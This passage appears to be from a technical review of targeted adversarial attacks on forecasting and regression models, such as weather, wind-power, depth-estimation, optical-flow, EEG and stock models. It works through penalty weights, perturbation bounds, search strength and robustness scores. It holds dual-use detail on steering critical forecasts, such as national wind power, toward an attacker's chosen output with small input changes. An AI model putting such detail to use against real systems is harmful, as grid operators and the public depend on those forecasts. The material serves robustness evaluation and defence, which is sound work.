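Even so, a fixed step can leave some error. With a bound of 3 and a step of 0.3, the forecast reaches 11.8 after six steps and 12.1 after seven, then alternates between the two. The target error never falls below 0.1, although raising each reading by 2 would eliminate it. A smaller step would leave less error but need more steps.

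An attack can't move an input further than the step size times the number of steps. Heinrich and colleagues set the bound ε to 0.15 and took 100 steps of 2ε/100, or 0.003. An input that always moves in the same direction reaches the bound after 50 steps, which leaves 50 for changes of direction.

### When a weak search looks like a trade-off

If a researcher attacks the temperature model at several bounds but always takes 20 steps of 0.01, no reading can move by more than 0.2.

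| Bound | Lowest attainable target error | Error found with 20 steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.8 |

The measured curve levels off at 1.8 because the search has run out of steps, not because the model cannot predict anything higher than 10.2. Published settings can come close to this. In the EEG study, the signed-step attack took about 25 steps of 0.001 with bounds of up to 0.03, so it could not reach the largest bounds.

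Too few steps can also make a defence look effective. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) tested image classifiers with two-valued weights against an attack by Carlini and Wagner. Adversarial training, or training a model on attacked inputs, seemed to help these classifiers considerably when the attack ran for 10 to 100 steps, but by 1,000 steps the benefit had shrunk to within random error. Carlini and Wagner's own paper contains a larger reversal, caused by the design of the attacks rather than the number of steps. A defence called defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but their new attacks succeeded every time.

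A large penalty weight can also lead a search to a larger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried weights from 0.01 to 100 on a classifier of handwritten digits. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. A perfect search would not show this increase. Their goal term is zero once the network assigns the chosen label, so when the weight is large enough for the best attack to succeed, raising it further cannot change which attack is best. They attribute the increase to greedy early steps, which reduce the goal term quickly and neglect the size of the perturbation.

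They therefore recommend the smallest weight at which the attack still succeeds, and find it by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidate weights. In 70 per cent of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5 per cent of the best they found with any weight, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent.

A simple check for a bounded attack is to double the number of steps and see whether the result improves. Heinrich and colleagues chose 100 steps because doubling them did not make the attack more successful. For a weighted attack, the corresponding check is whether more iterations reduce the perturbation size. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) chose its settings so that more iterations did not reduce it further. Neither check rules out a better perturbation in a different direction, so Carlini and Wagner also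 start from several random points near the original input.

### The penalty weight in a linear model

The temperature model shows exactly what the weight does. Suppose the attacker minimises

‖δ‖² + c(w·δ − 2)²

where w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the size is in the L2 norm, and w·δ is the rise in the forecast. The second term is the squared target error multiplied by the weight. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero, which gives

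δ = c(2 − w·δ)w

The perturbation is therefore always a multiple of w, whatever the value of c. The weight changes its length but not its direction. Taking the dot product of both sides with w, and using w·w = 0.38, gives the rise in the forecast:

w·δ = 2 × 0.38c / (1 + 0.38c)

| Weight c | Rise in forecast | Target error | L2 size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.42 | 2.57 |
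| 100 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 3.16 |

With a finite weight c, the forecast approaches 12 but never reaches it. Close to the target, the squared error is so flat that removing the last bit of it lowers the objective less than the extra perturbation raises it. An exact hit needs a perturbation of size 3.24, and the attacker can get as close to that size as he likes by raising c.

For every L2 bound ε below 3.24, there is a penalty weight c that produces the same perturbation. A bound of 2.57 corresponds to a weight of 10, and a bound of 2 to a weight of about 4.2. Increasing c from zero therefore traces the same curve as varying ε.

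But the match holds only for one input and one target. A weight of 10 closes 79 per cent of the gap between the original forecast and the target, whatever the gap is, so raising the target from 12 to 14 would double the perturbation to 5.14. A bound of 2.57 would prevent that increase but close only 40 per cent of the larger gap. A bound therefore works better for an attacker who must stay below a detector's threshold on every input, unless the attacker adjusts the weight each time.

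The weight c also depends on the forecast's units. If a wind power forecast is expressed as a percentage of capacity instead of a fraction, every squared error becomes 10,000 times larger, so the attacker has to divide c by 10,000 to get the same attack.

### When the weight and the bound give different attacks

In the linear model, the bound and the weight give the same trade-offs because the trade-off curve is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between two of its points. For example, averaging the best perturbations for bounds of 1 and 3 gives a perturbation of size at most 2. Because the model is linear, the target error of this perturbation is at most the average of the other two errors. The lowest error at a bound of 2 therefore lies on or below the straight line between the points for 1 and 3.

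A neural network's forecast from the average of two inputs need not be the average of its two forecasts, so its trade-off curve can bulge. Suppose an attacker can achieve only three combinations of perturbation size and target error: (0, 10), (5, 8) and (10, 0). If he minimises size + c × error, their totals are:

| Size | Error | Total for any c | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
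| 0 | 10 | 10c | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 + 8c | 9 | 13 | 29 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The pair (5, 8) has a lower sum than (0, 10) only if c is above 2.5, and a lower sum than (10, 0) only if c is below 0.625. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the attacker never gets this pair by minimising the sum. With a bound of 5, the attacker does get it, because (10, 0) exceeds the bound and (0, 10) has a higher error.

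Suppose the attacker has a bound of 5 but tries to meet it by adjusting the penalty weight c, as Dang-Nhu and colleagues did. Every weight above 1 gives a perturbation of 10, which exceeds the bound, and every weight below 1 gives no perturbation. He is left with an error of 10, although he could have reached 8 within the bound.

A wind power model could plausibly have such a curve, because turbines generate almost nothing in light wind and their output climbs steeply as the wind strengthens. On a calm day, the first additions to the wind speed would barely move the forecast, and later ones would move it much more.

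Carlini and Wagner state that for some c the weighted problem has the same solution as the smallest-perturbation problem. Szegedy and colleagues claim an exact match only for convex losses, and an approximation for neural networks. The three pairs are compatible with both claims, because any weight above 1 selects (10, 0), the smallest perturbation that reaches the target. The only pair the weighted sum misses is the middle one, which partly reaches the target.

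Which points the weighted sum misses also depends on whether the attacker squares the two terms. With size² + c × error² and c = 1, the totals are 100, 89 and 100, so the attacker gets the middle pair because its total is lowest. But squaring doesn't recover every missed point. If the middle pair were (5, 9), no value of c would select it.

Even a convex curve can cause difficulty if it is straight. Suppose the attacker on the temperature model minimises the L2 size of the perturbation plus c times the target error, with neither term squared. Each degree of forecast change requires 1.62 units of perturbation. The attacker therefore does best to leave the input alone if c is below 1.62, and to go all the way to the target if c is above it. At exactly 1.62, both ends and every point between them are equally good. Carlini and Wagner derive the same threshold for classifiers, where c has to exceed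 the inverse of the gradient's size before the search makes any progress.

### The bound allowed and the size used

A bound limits the perturbation but gives the attacker no reason to make it smaller than the bound allows. If the bound on the temperature model is 3 in the L-infinity norm, raising the three readings by (2, 2, 2) hits the target exactly, and so does changing them by (3, 3, −2), since 1.5 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 2. Both changes respect the bound, so they are equally good solutions to the bounded problem, although their L2 sizes are 3.46 and 4.69. Which one the attacker finds depends on where the search starts and what steps it takes.

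Signed steps can make the perturbation larger than necessary when the researcher measures size in another norm. Suppose the first station has a weight of 0.98 and the other two have 0.01 each. Projected gradient descent still moves all three readings equally, so raising the forecast by 2 takes a change of (2, 2, 2), which has an L2 size of about 3.46. Changing the first reading alone would achieve the same rise with an L2 size of about 2.04. An attack that minimises a weighted sum with the L2 norm would leave the other two readings almost unchanged.

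Once an attack reaches its target, raising ε further either changes nothing or adds needless perturbation. A graph of error against ε can therefore hide the fact that another attack might achieve the same error at the same ε with a much smaller change to the input. For this reason, Deng and colleagues plot both measured closeness and target error against the bound. A weighted attack may have no ε, so the only fair way to compare it with a bounded attack is to measure the perturbations they produce in the same norm.

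### Budgets and costs in an early forecasting attack

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, combined a weighted penalty and a hard budget in one framework for forecasting. Despite the title, the paper covers the kind of attack discussed here, in which the attacker alters the recent values fed into a trained model and leaves the training data unchanged. She minimises the sum of the attack's effort and the distance between the attacked forecast and her target, while keeping the perturbation within a budget, β.

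An autoregressive model forecasts a series from its own past values. In the running example, each day's forecast is 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value of the day before that. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, Wednesday's forecast is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. The model then uses 0.4 as Wednesday's value to forecast Thursday, and so on.

The attacker cannot obtain every target this way. Suppose she wants 1, 10 and 10 for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. If the first two forecasts are 1 and 10, the Friday forecast must be 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4. Alfeld and colleagues call the distance from her target to the closest achievable forecast her "disappointment", and a larger budget cannot reduce it.

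They match different limits to different attackers:

- A hacker inflates a website's traffic figures with a network of hijacked computers. She can add at most β false visits a day and cannot remove real ones. This is an L-infinity bound restricted to increases.
- A trader has a stock of a commodity and uses it to inflate past figures. Her changes can add up to at most β over all days, which is an L1 bound, again restricted to increases.
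- A paper mill alters its electricity use to mislead a forecast of demand. It has no fixed limit but pays for every change, at a cost that Alfeld and colleagues approximate as quadratic. A weight, λ, says how much this cost matters.

The paper mill's problem has the same form as the penalised temperature example, but with several forecasts and possibly different penalties for different days. A single matrix formula gives its solution. With hard budgets, the problem becomes a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. These problems are convex, so the solver finds the best attack and the measured trade-off curve matches the true one.

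Their experiments cover only the hard budgets. In one, they fitted a model to US natural gas prices from 2014 and forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted price spikes of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted equally large dips. Both could only raise past prices, by a total of no more than 0.1. The first attacker came very close to the best forecast achievable for her target. The second missed the dip on the fifth day. Her constraints caused this part of her target error, since an attack without them would have produced the dip.

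Alfeld and colleagues also varied a daily budget for 1,000 targets and compared the optimal attack with two weaker searches. The first altered past values one at a time, and the second picked the best of 100 random perturbations. At a budget of zero, all three necessarily gave the same result. As the budget grew, the random search fell further behind the optimal attack, while the one-at-a-time search stayed fairly close. A researcher who relied on random search would therefore have underestimated how much a larger budget helps the attacker.

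Later forecasting attacks combine penalties and limits in other ways. *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) presents a method that makes forecasts follow a target path over time while minimising the attacker's effort, and extends it to nonlinear models. In their second attack on FourCastNet, Arif and colleagues add penalties that start only when a weather variable exceeds a set limit. Such a penalty works as a soft bound, because the attacker can still exceed the limit if the reduction in target error outweighs the penalty.

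## What experiments found when the limits were varied

Deng and colleagues varied both the perturbation bound and the penalty weight in their attacks on weather forecasting models. Other researchers have varied the bound in attacks on models that forecast electricity demand, estimate distances in photographs or track motion in video.

### The weather models and their targets

Deng and colleagues attacked two neural networks. CLCRN forecasts daily temperature or precipitation at 1,320 grid points over North America, using 12 days of data to predict the next 12. FourCastNet, which they adapted to forecast one variable at a time, predicts temperature or solar radiation at 2,048 points around the globe. It uses 12 six-hour steps of data to predict the next 12, which cover three days. They attacked CLCRN on data from 2020 to 2023 and FourCastNet on data from 2018, none of which was used to train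 either model.

Each attack targeted the forecast for one location. For temperature, the target was 9 to 10 kelvin above the original forecast if that forecast was below the median of the data, and 9 to 10 kelvin below it otherwise. These shifts are large compared with the models' average errors without an attack, which are 3.4 kelvin for CLCRN and 1.8 kelvin for FourCastNet. For precipitation, the goal was to turn an ordinary forecast into one among the wettest 5 per cent of recorded values, or a very wet forecast into one in the driest quarter.

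The desired change was largest at the fifth or sixth step and faded before and after it. On the global grid, the target also included smaller changes in the eight neighbouring cells, so the false forecast would look smooth. Everywhere else, the target was the original forecast.

For North America, the targets were ten large US cities. Deng and colleagues attacked each of the 96 test inputs once per city, and did this five times with new target values each time, for a total of 4,800 attacks per variable. The global data had 60 test inputs with ten randomly placed targets each, and the same procedure gave 3,000 attacks per variable.

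### Loosening the bound

Deng and colleagues varied the bound for older attacks on CLCRN's precipitation forecasts, but not for their own. Three of the older attacks follow the gradient, including the wind power attack by Heinrich and colleagues. A fourth adds random noise several times and keeps the version whose forecast is closest to the target.

As the bound grew, the gradient attacks came closer to the target and changed the input more. The noise attack still missed by a wide margin. Deng and colleagues published these results as a graph without printed values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its rate.

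A search with too few steps probably did not distort these curves, because Deng and colleagues ran at least 1,000 steps and, like Heinrich and colleagues, set the step size to twice the bound divided by the number of steps.

Off-target error also rose with the bound. Part of this rise is unavoidable. The attacker wants the forecast outside the target area to stay the same, so off-target error is zero when the bound is zero and the input can't change. Once the input can change, almost any perturbation that moves the forecast for one city will also move it slightly elsewhere.

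### Raising the penalty

Deng and colleagues tested the penalty weight, λ, by running their own attack, FABLE, on CLCRN's temperature forecasts. FABLE minimises target error plus λ times the size of the perturbation, which it measures after splitting the input into coarse and fine patterns. Raising λ therefore shrinks the perturbation. All figures are in standardised units.

| Penalty weight λ | Target error | Off-target error | Perturbation size |
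|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.379 | 1.360 | 0.0301 |
| 0.000001 | 0.393 | 1.356 | 0.0135 |
| 0.00001 | 0.459 | 1.168 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0001 | 0.575 | 1.439 | 0.0006 |
| 0.001 | 2.050 | 4.287 | 0.0004 |

Target error rises and perturbation size falls at every step, but the exchange rate between them changes enormously:

| Change in λ | Target error | Perturbation size | Extra error per 0.001 of size saved |
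|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.000001 | +4% | −55% | 0.0009 |
| 0.000001 to 0.00001 | +17% | −81% | 0.006 |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | +25% | −76% | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | +257% | −33% | 7 |

The first two increases in λ make the perturbation twelve times smaller and raise target error by only 21 per cent. The last increase multiplies target error by 3.6 and shrinks the already tiny perturbation by only a third. Because the published sizes have only four decimal places, the true reduction could be from 18 to 46 per cent. Even so, target error would rise far more per unit of perturbation removed than in the step before.

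At the heaviest penalty, the attack nearly fails. Its target error is 2.05, only slightly below the 2.22 that random noise produced in the study's main comparison.

The 4 per cent rise in the first row is too small to mean much. At λ = 0.000001, the main comparison gives a target error of 0.375 and the penalty experiment gives 0.393, a larger difference than the rise. The fall in perturbation size is much clearer, but it may not reflect a real trade-off. With λ at zero, there is no penalty on changes that do not bring the forecast closer to the target, and the first small penalty may mostly remove those changes.

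The steadily rising price is also partly a product of the method, since minimising a weighted sum skips any bulge in the trade-off curve. (This holds only roughly here, because the measures that FABLE minimises differ from those in the table.)

Off-target error is lowest when λ is 0.00001, at 14 per cent below its level with no penalty, and rises only at higher values. Deng and colleagues, however, write that both kinds of error increase substantially once λ reaches 0.00001. An attacker could therefore prefer this value to the 0.000001 that they used in their main experiments. On these figures, the change would cut the perturbation by another four-fifths and disturb the rest of the forecast less, but raise target error by 17 per cent.

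The highest off-target error, 4.29, occurs with the smallest perturbation, even though leaving the input unchanged would reduce that error to zero. The search may have been jumping back and forth around a better solution because its steps were too large. With a bound of 2.5 and 1,000 to 2,000 steps, each step is 0.0025 to 0.005, several times the average change of 0.0004.

### The sizes in kelvin

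For the global temperature data, the bound of 2.5 standard deviations allows a change of about 53 kelvin at any single point. Adding that to the median temperature would give 63 degrees Celsius, which is hotter than any value in the dataset, so the bound does almost nothing to keep individual temperatures plausible.

FABLE changed FourCastNet's temperature input by only about 0.18 kelvin on average, if the reported change of 0.0087 is an average per input value and not a sum.

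The results for a one-step attack support reading the reported size as an average. This attack changes every input value by a step of the same size, and its reported size is 0.1000 on both temperature datasets. One dataset has 15,840 values per input and the other 24,576, so equal steps would give different sums but the same average. If 0.0087 were a sum over 24,576 values, each value would change on average by less than a hundred-thousandth of a kelvin, which could hardly shift a forecast by 9.

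The published average does not rule out large, conspicuous changes to a few readings. An attacker who altered 85 of the 24,576 values by the full 53 kelvin, and left the others alone, would also produce an average change of about 0.18 kelvin.

Target error can also be converted to an average in kelvin. Deng and colleagues report a target error of 3.05 for FABLE on this dataset, apparently calculated as a sum. If the target covers nine grid cells at all 12 steps, the sum has 108 terms and the average miss is about 0.6 kelvin. In that case, an average input change of 0.18 kelvin moved the forecast most of the way to a target whose peak was 9 to 10 kelvin from the original.

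The same conversion is not possible for the penalty experiment because the paper's statistics for the North American temperatures are inconsistent. The paper reports a standard deviation of 38.33 kelvin, but the quartiles and extremes in the same table imply a maximum of about 31.

### Looser bounds in other tasks

Other studies also find that target error falls as the bound loosens, which is expected because a perfect search can never do worse under a looser bound. It is more useful to know how quickly the error falls, and how much of the original gap between forecast and target remains when the bound is small enough for the input changes to escape notice.

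Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, attacked networks that estimate the distance to every point in a single photograph. Their main experiments used 200 street scenes and a network called Monodepth2. The simplest attack aimed to make every distance in the original depth map 5 or 10 per cent longer or shorter. They limited the change to each colour value to 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the loosest limit is about 5 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

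| Bound on each colour value | Error when the target is 5% away | Error when the target is 10% away |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 5% | about 10% |
| 0.002 | about 1% | about 3% |
| 0.02 | below 0.5% | below 0.5% |

Even under the tightest bound, the attack closes about four-fifths of the smaller gap and seven-tenths of the larger one. A bound ten times looser lets it close most of what is left. The first part of the allowance therefore helps the attacker far more than the rest.

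Optical flow shows a similar pattern. An optical flow network compares two successive video frames and predicts how far and in which direction each pixel has moved. In *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) tried to make five such networks predict no motion. They limited the L2 norm of the perturbation, scaled so that a bound of 0.01 allows a typical change of 1 per cent of the colour range, and tested five bounds from 0.0005 to 0.05.

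When the typical change in the colours was limited to 0.005, or half a per cent, an attack on the widely used network RAFT left the predicted motion an average of 3.5 pixels from the target. The error with no attack should be close to 32.4 pixels, which was the error left by a version of the attack that failed to change its starting perturbation. On that estimate, the attack closed 89 per cent of the gap. At a limit of 0.05, it erased the predicted motion.

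Not every model's forecasts shift this easily. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked a network that uses the past 168 hours of a household's electricity consumption to forecast the next 24, aiming to lower its forecast for the 18th hour by 50 per cent. With a bound of 0.8, half of the forecasts fell by at least 20 per cent, so in the typical case the attack covered only two-fifths of the distance to its target. Raising the bound to 1.0 increased the share of forecasts that fell by at least 20 per cent to 70 per cent.

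Those bounds also allow larger changes than they may seem to. For stock prices, Dang-Nhu and colleagues measure the size of a perturbation as the L2 norm of the percentage changes. If they use the same norm for electricity, a perturbation of size 0.8 spread evenly over 168 hours changes every reading by about 6 per cent.

In the stock experiments, a model uses 241 daily prices of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to forecast the next ten. The attacker tries to turn a decision to buy into a decision to sell, or the reverse. The first successes appeared at a bound of about 0.01. At a bound of 0.1, which allows a change of about 0.6 per cent in each of the 241 prices, the attack succeeded in about 80 per cent of cases when the model also received information about a later price. The success rate was very similar without that information. An attack counts as a success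 if the forecast crosses a threshold, so these rates do not show how close the forecasts came to their targets.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues also varied the penalty weight on the stock data, from 0.01 to 1,000,000. Their weight multiplies the target error instead of the perturbation size, so raising it has the opposite effect to raising λ. Higher weights brought the forecast closer to the target and made the perturbation larger on average, the same trade-off Deng and colleagues found.

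### Distant and unfamiliar targets

How much an attack can achieve within a given bound also depends on the target. Schmalfuss and colleagues tested a second target on RAFT, in which every pixel moves in the opposite direction to the original prediction. Reversing a predicted motion requires changing the prediction exactly twice as much as reducing it to zero.

| Target | Original gap (pixels, estimated) | Error at a bound of 0.005 | Share of gap closed |
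|---|---|---|---|
| No motion | 32.4 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Reversed motion | 64.7 | 18.8 | 71% |

Doubling the distance to the target makes the remaining error more than five times as large. When the target is reversed motion, the attack moves the prediction about 46 pixels instead of 29, but the extra movement is much smaller than the extra distance. A study that tested only the easier target would greatly overstate what an attack limited to half a per cent can achieve.

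Wong and colleagues found the same when they tried to make whole scenes appear up to 30 per cent nearer or farther. The tightest bound, 0.002, was too small for these larger shifts, but attacks using the loosest, 0.02, still brought the prediction close to the target.

Changing the shape of the scene was harder than changing its scale. The attack used about twice as much perturbation to make the network predict a left-right mirror image of the street as it needed to add 10 per cent to every distance. Turning the scene upside down was harder still. Even with a bound of 0.02, the error stayed at about 15 per cent, and in some attempts parts of the cars remained at the bottom of the depth map.

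Wong and colleagues trace this to the training data. In street photographs, the road near the camera is at the bottom of the image and distant objects are higher up. When they gave the network an ordinary photograph turned upside down, it still predicted short distances at the bottom, where the sky now was. For a network trained on indoor scenes, the upside-down target was easier to reach than the mirror-image target.

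The distance between two depth maps therefore poorly predicts how large a perturbation is needed to change one into the other. As in the two-hour linear model, the pattern of the change also matters. A network trained on streets seems to respond very weakly to any perturbation that would put the road above the sky. Replacing the scene with a different real street is much easier. Such attacks removed cars and added walls with perturbations only slightly larger than those needed to produce the mirror image.

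Wong and colleagues report a perturbation size of 0.0124 for making the scene appear 5 per cent nearer and 0.0160 for 10 per cent. If these were the smallest perturbations that reach each target, the second should be about twice the first, but it is only 29 per cent larger. The attack limits the perturbation's size but does not penalise it within that limit, so it can use a larger perturbation than the target requires.

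The unit of these sizes is also unclear. The reported size for the mirror image is 0.0326, but no colour value could change by more than 0.02, so the figure cannot be an average per colour value. It could be an average per pixel, with the changes to the three colours added together. The sizes can still be compared within the study, but not directly with those from the weather study.

### The effect of the search method

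Published errors at a given bound depend on how strong the attack is as well as how vulnerable the model is. This effect can be large, as Schmalfuss and colleagues found when they attacked RAFT. They varied only the distance measure that the attack minimised, and kept the network, the zero-motion target and the bound of 0.005 the same.

| Distance the attack minimises | Remaining error (pixels) |
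|---|---|
| Average distance between predicted and target motion | 3.5 |
| Average squared distance | 7.5 |
| Difference in direction only | 32.4 |

The last attack fails because it tries to match the direction of motion, and a pixel that does not move has no direction. Squared distance is an ordinary choice, but it leaves twice the error of the best attack, so anyone who relied on it would overestimate how hard RAFT is to manipulate.

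Schmalfuss and colleagues also compared their attack with an older one that takes signed steps and stops as soon as it could have reached the bound, leaving no steps to correct its direction. Their attack came closer to the target on all five networks at every bound.

In the depth study, Wong and colleagues tested an attack designed for classifiers, which pulls the output towards the target and pushes it away from the original answer. The push helps against a classifier because lowering the probability of one category raises that of the others. In a regression model, however, the push can keep moving the output away from the original value after it has passed the target. The attack overshot in this way, and its error was higher than that of a simple attack under the same bound.

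The electricity and stock models are difficult to attack because they predict probability distributions, so the attacker has to estimate the gradient from random samples of possible futures. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared two ways of estimating it. On the stock decisions, with a bound of 0.1, the better one succeeded in 16 per cent more cases.

*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) fixes the required change in the output and measures how much each attack perturbs the input. The models estimate a driver's drowsiness or a person's reaction time from recordings of brain activity. An attack succeeds if it raises the estimate by at least 0.2, a large change for models whose average output is between about 0.24 and 0.54. The table gives the results for a small neural network, tested on people whose recordings were not in its training data.

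| Model output | Attack | Average rise in output | L2 size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Weighted sum | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drowsiness | Signed steps | 0.26 | 1.34 |
| Drowsiness | Random noise | 0.00 | 1.49 |
| Reaction time | Weighted sum | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Reaction time | Signed steps | 0.26 | 2.31 |
| Reaction time | Random noise | 0.00 | 2.40 |

Both deliberate attacks succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, but the attack with signed steps used a perturbation three to four times as large. It also raised the output further than necessary, because the target was one-sided, with no penalty for a larger rise. This overshoot explains only part of the difference in perturbation size, since signed steps also change inputs that have little influence on the output.

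Random noise never succeeded, even though its perturbations were slightly larger than those of either attack, because its effects largely cancel.

These experiments test only one required change in the forecast, so they do not measure how much larger the input changes must be as the target moves further away. However, they show how easily a poor search can make the input changes larger than necessary.

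### One perturbation for several inputs or models

So far, each perturbation was tailored to one input and one model. An attacker may not be able to do this. If he has to prepare the perturbation before he sees the video, for example, the same one must work on every pair of frames.

Schmalfuss and colleagues tested this case with the same bound of 0.005 and the target of no motion. On RAFT, perturbations tailored to each pair of frames left an error of 3.8 pixels, slightly higher than the earlier 3.5 because they used a different method to keep colours within the valid range. The best shared perturbation left an error of 28.5 pixels. The original gap was about 32.4 pixels, so the tailored perturbations closed 88 per cent of it and the shared one closed 12 per cent. The shared perturbation did better on SpyNet, a simpler network, but its error there was still 14.2 pixels, compared with 4.5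 for tailored perturbations.

If an attacker does not know the model and prepares the attack on another one, a looser bound can leave the forecast further from the target, even though it helps on the model used for preparation. Wong and colleagues made perturbations for Monodepth2 and tested them on its predecessor, Monodepth, which has a similar design, and then did the reverse. The perturbations transferred less well as the bound grew. Wong and colleagues suggest that larger perturbations may fit the first model too closely.

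Adding the two perturbations affected both networks. At a bound of 0.002, the sum was almost as effective on each network as the perturbation made for that network, but it became less effective as the bound grew. A single perturbation optimised for both networks from the start brought each one as close to the target, at every bound, as a perturbation made for that network alone.

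## How the model under attack changes the price of a target

Under the same perturbation bound, an attacker may be able to make one model predict almost anything but barely change another model's forecast. Heinrich and colleagues found both extremes when they attacked two wind power models, in a study they released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024.

### The two models

The model that forecasts Germany's total wind power is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes small filters across wind maps to pick out local patterns. It uses ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition design. The model for a single wind farm is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which works through a series step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. It forecasts the farm's power for the next eight hours, using the farm's measured output for the past 12 hours and a predicted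 wind speed for each hour of the forecast.

The attacks altered only the wind speeds. Someone attacking the LSTM therefore controls eight numbers, while someone attacking the CNN controls 42,500 for every hour of the forecast.

Heinrich and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each of ten Australian wind farms and a separate CNN on each of eight periods of German data. Without an attack, the root mean square error averaged 12.90 per cent of installed capacity for the LSTMs and 5.24 per cent for the CNNs. They then ran the same targeted attack on both kinds of model, using projected gradient descent towards the rising, falling, constant and zigzag patterns with a bound of 0.15 standard deviations.

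### A bound from turbine physics

Heinrich and colleagues based the bound, about 0.5 metres per second, on the power curve of the Enercon E-115. They chose this turbine because Enercon led the German market from 2016 to 2018 and the E-115 was the type it installed most in each of those years.

If every turbine in Germany behaved like an E-115, no permitted change to the wind speeds could alter the true output by more than 10 per cent of capacity. An attacker could therefore move a physically correct model's forecast by at most that much. If the target were 40 percentage points away from the original forecast, the attacker could get no closer than 30.

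The conversion is approximate because power curves differ between turbines. Heinrich and colleagues also standardised the wind speeds separately for each farm and each German period, so 0.15 standard deviations is not exactly the same change in wind speed in every case.

### Scoring the attacks

Heinrich and colleagues propose three scores, which all run from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). The Performance Robustness Score, PRS, compares the forecast's error before and after the attack. The Deformation Robustness Score, DRS, compares its distance from the target before and after. With RMSE for root mean square error, y for the true values and t for the target, they are:

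PRS = min( exp(1 − RMSE(f(x + δ), y) / RMSE(f(x), y)), 1 )

DRS = min( exp(1 − RMSE(f(x), t) / RMSE(f(x + δ), t)), 1 )

(A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) The Total Adversarial Robustness Score, TARS, is the harmonic mean of the two:

TARS = 2 × PRS × DRS / (PRS + DRS)

TARS is the harmonic mean of PRS and DRS, so it is low whenever either score is low. With a PRS of 0.90 and a DRS of 0.01, for example, TARS is 0.02, whereas the ordinary average is 0.46. This suits a grid operator, who needs a model that neither follows the attacker's target nor becomes useless in some other way. A more general version of TARS has a parameter that gives DRS more or less weight than PRS.

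DRS is the relevant score for the trade-off between target error and perturbation size. Solving its formula for the share of the original distance that remains gives 1 / (1 − ln DRS), which converts the score back into target error.

| DRS | Fall in the distance to the target |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | None, or the forecast moved away |
| 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 41% |
| 0.10 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 82% |
| 0.0001 | 90% |

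When scores are rounded to two decimal places, every attack that removes more than about 84 per cent of the distance scores 0.00, so a fairly close hit and a perfect one look the same in the published figures.

Heinrich and colleagues calculated the scores for each forecast and then averaged them, so converting an average score gives only a rough estimate of the average change in distance or error. Suppose an attack removes 95 per cent of the distance to the target for nine forecasts and none for a tenth. The average DRS is 0.10, which converts to a fall of 70 per cent, but the true average fall is about 86 per cent. In the study's own results, the CNN's average PRS of 0.05 under untargeted attack converts to a fourfold increase in error, but the average error grew almost ninefold, from 5.24 to 46.18 per cent of capacity.

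PRS also depends on the model's original accuracy. An attack that adds 5 percentage points of error gives a PRS of 0.68 for a model with the LSTM's original error and 0.39 for one with the CNN's. The more accurate model therefore looks more fragile, even though the attack adds the same error to both.

### What the attacks achieved

The table shows the average DRS for each target, with ordinary training and with adversarial training (training on attacked inputs).

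| Target | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, adversarial | CNN, ordinary | CNN, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Falling | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Constant | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Zigzag | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

With ordinary training, the attack brought the LSTM's forecast about 9 to 12 per cent closer to the target. It brought the CNN's forecast at least three-quarters of the way to the target, and probably much further in the typical case. TARS was below 0.00000045 for at least three-quarters of the CNN's forecasts, whichever target the attacker chose. To produce a TARS that low, the attack must have either removed at least 94 per cent of the distance to the target or made the forecast's error at least 15 times larger.

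The zigzag was no harder to reach than the realistic patterns, even though national wind power does not jump up and down from hour to hour. This suggests the CNN itself does little to limit what an attacker can make it predict.

The untargeted attack raised the CNN's average forecast error from 5.24 to 46.18 per cent of capacity, so it must have moved the forecasts by at least 40.9 percentage points on average. That is about four times the physical limit of 10 points, and a few turbines with steeper power curves could not explain so large an excess. The same attack raised the LSTM's error only from 12.90 to 15.30 per cent.

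Results were less uniform for semi-targeted attacks, which push the forecast into a chosen range. Heinrich and colleagues maximised the error minus a penalty, weighted at 1,000, for leaving the range. The LSTM's DRS was between 0.78 and 0.87. The CNN's was between 0.04 and 0.18 for the upper three ranges but 0.59 for the lowest, from zero to a quarter of capacity. The DRS formula may explain much of that exception. If the original forecast is already inside the range, its distance from the range is zero and DRS is automatically 1, so calm days count as failed attacks.

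### When the altered input fits the false forecast

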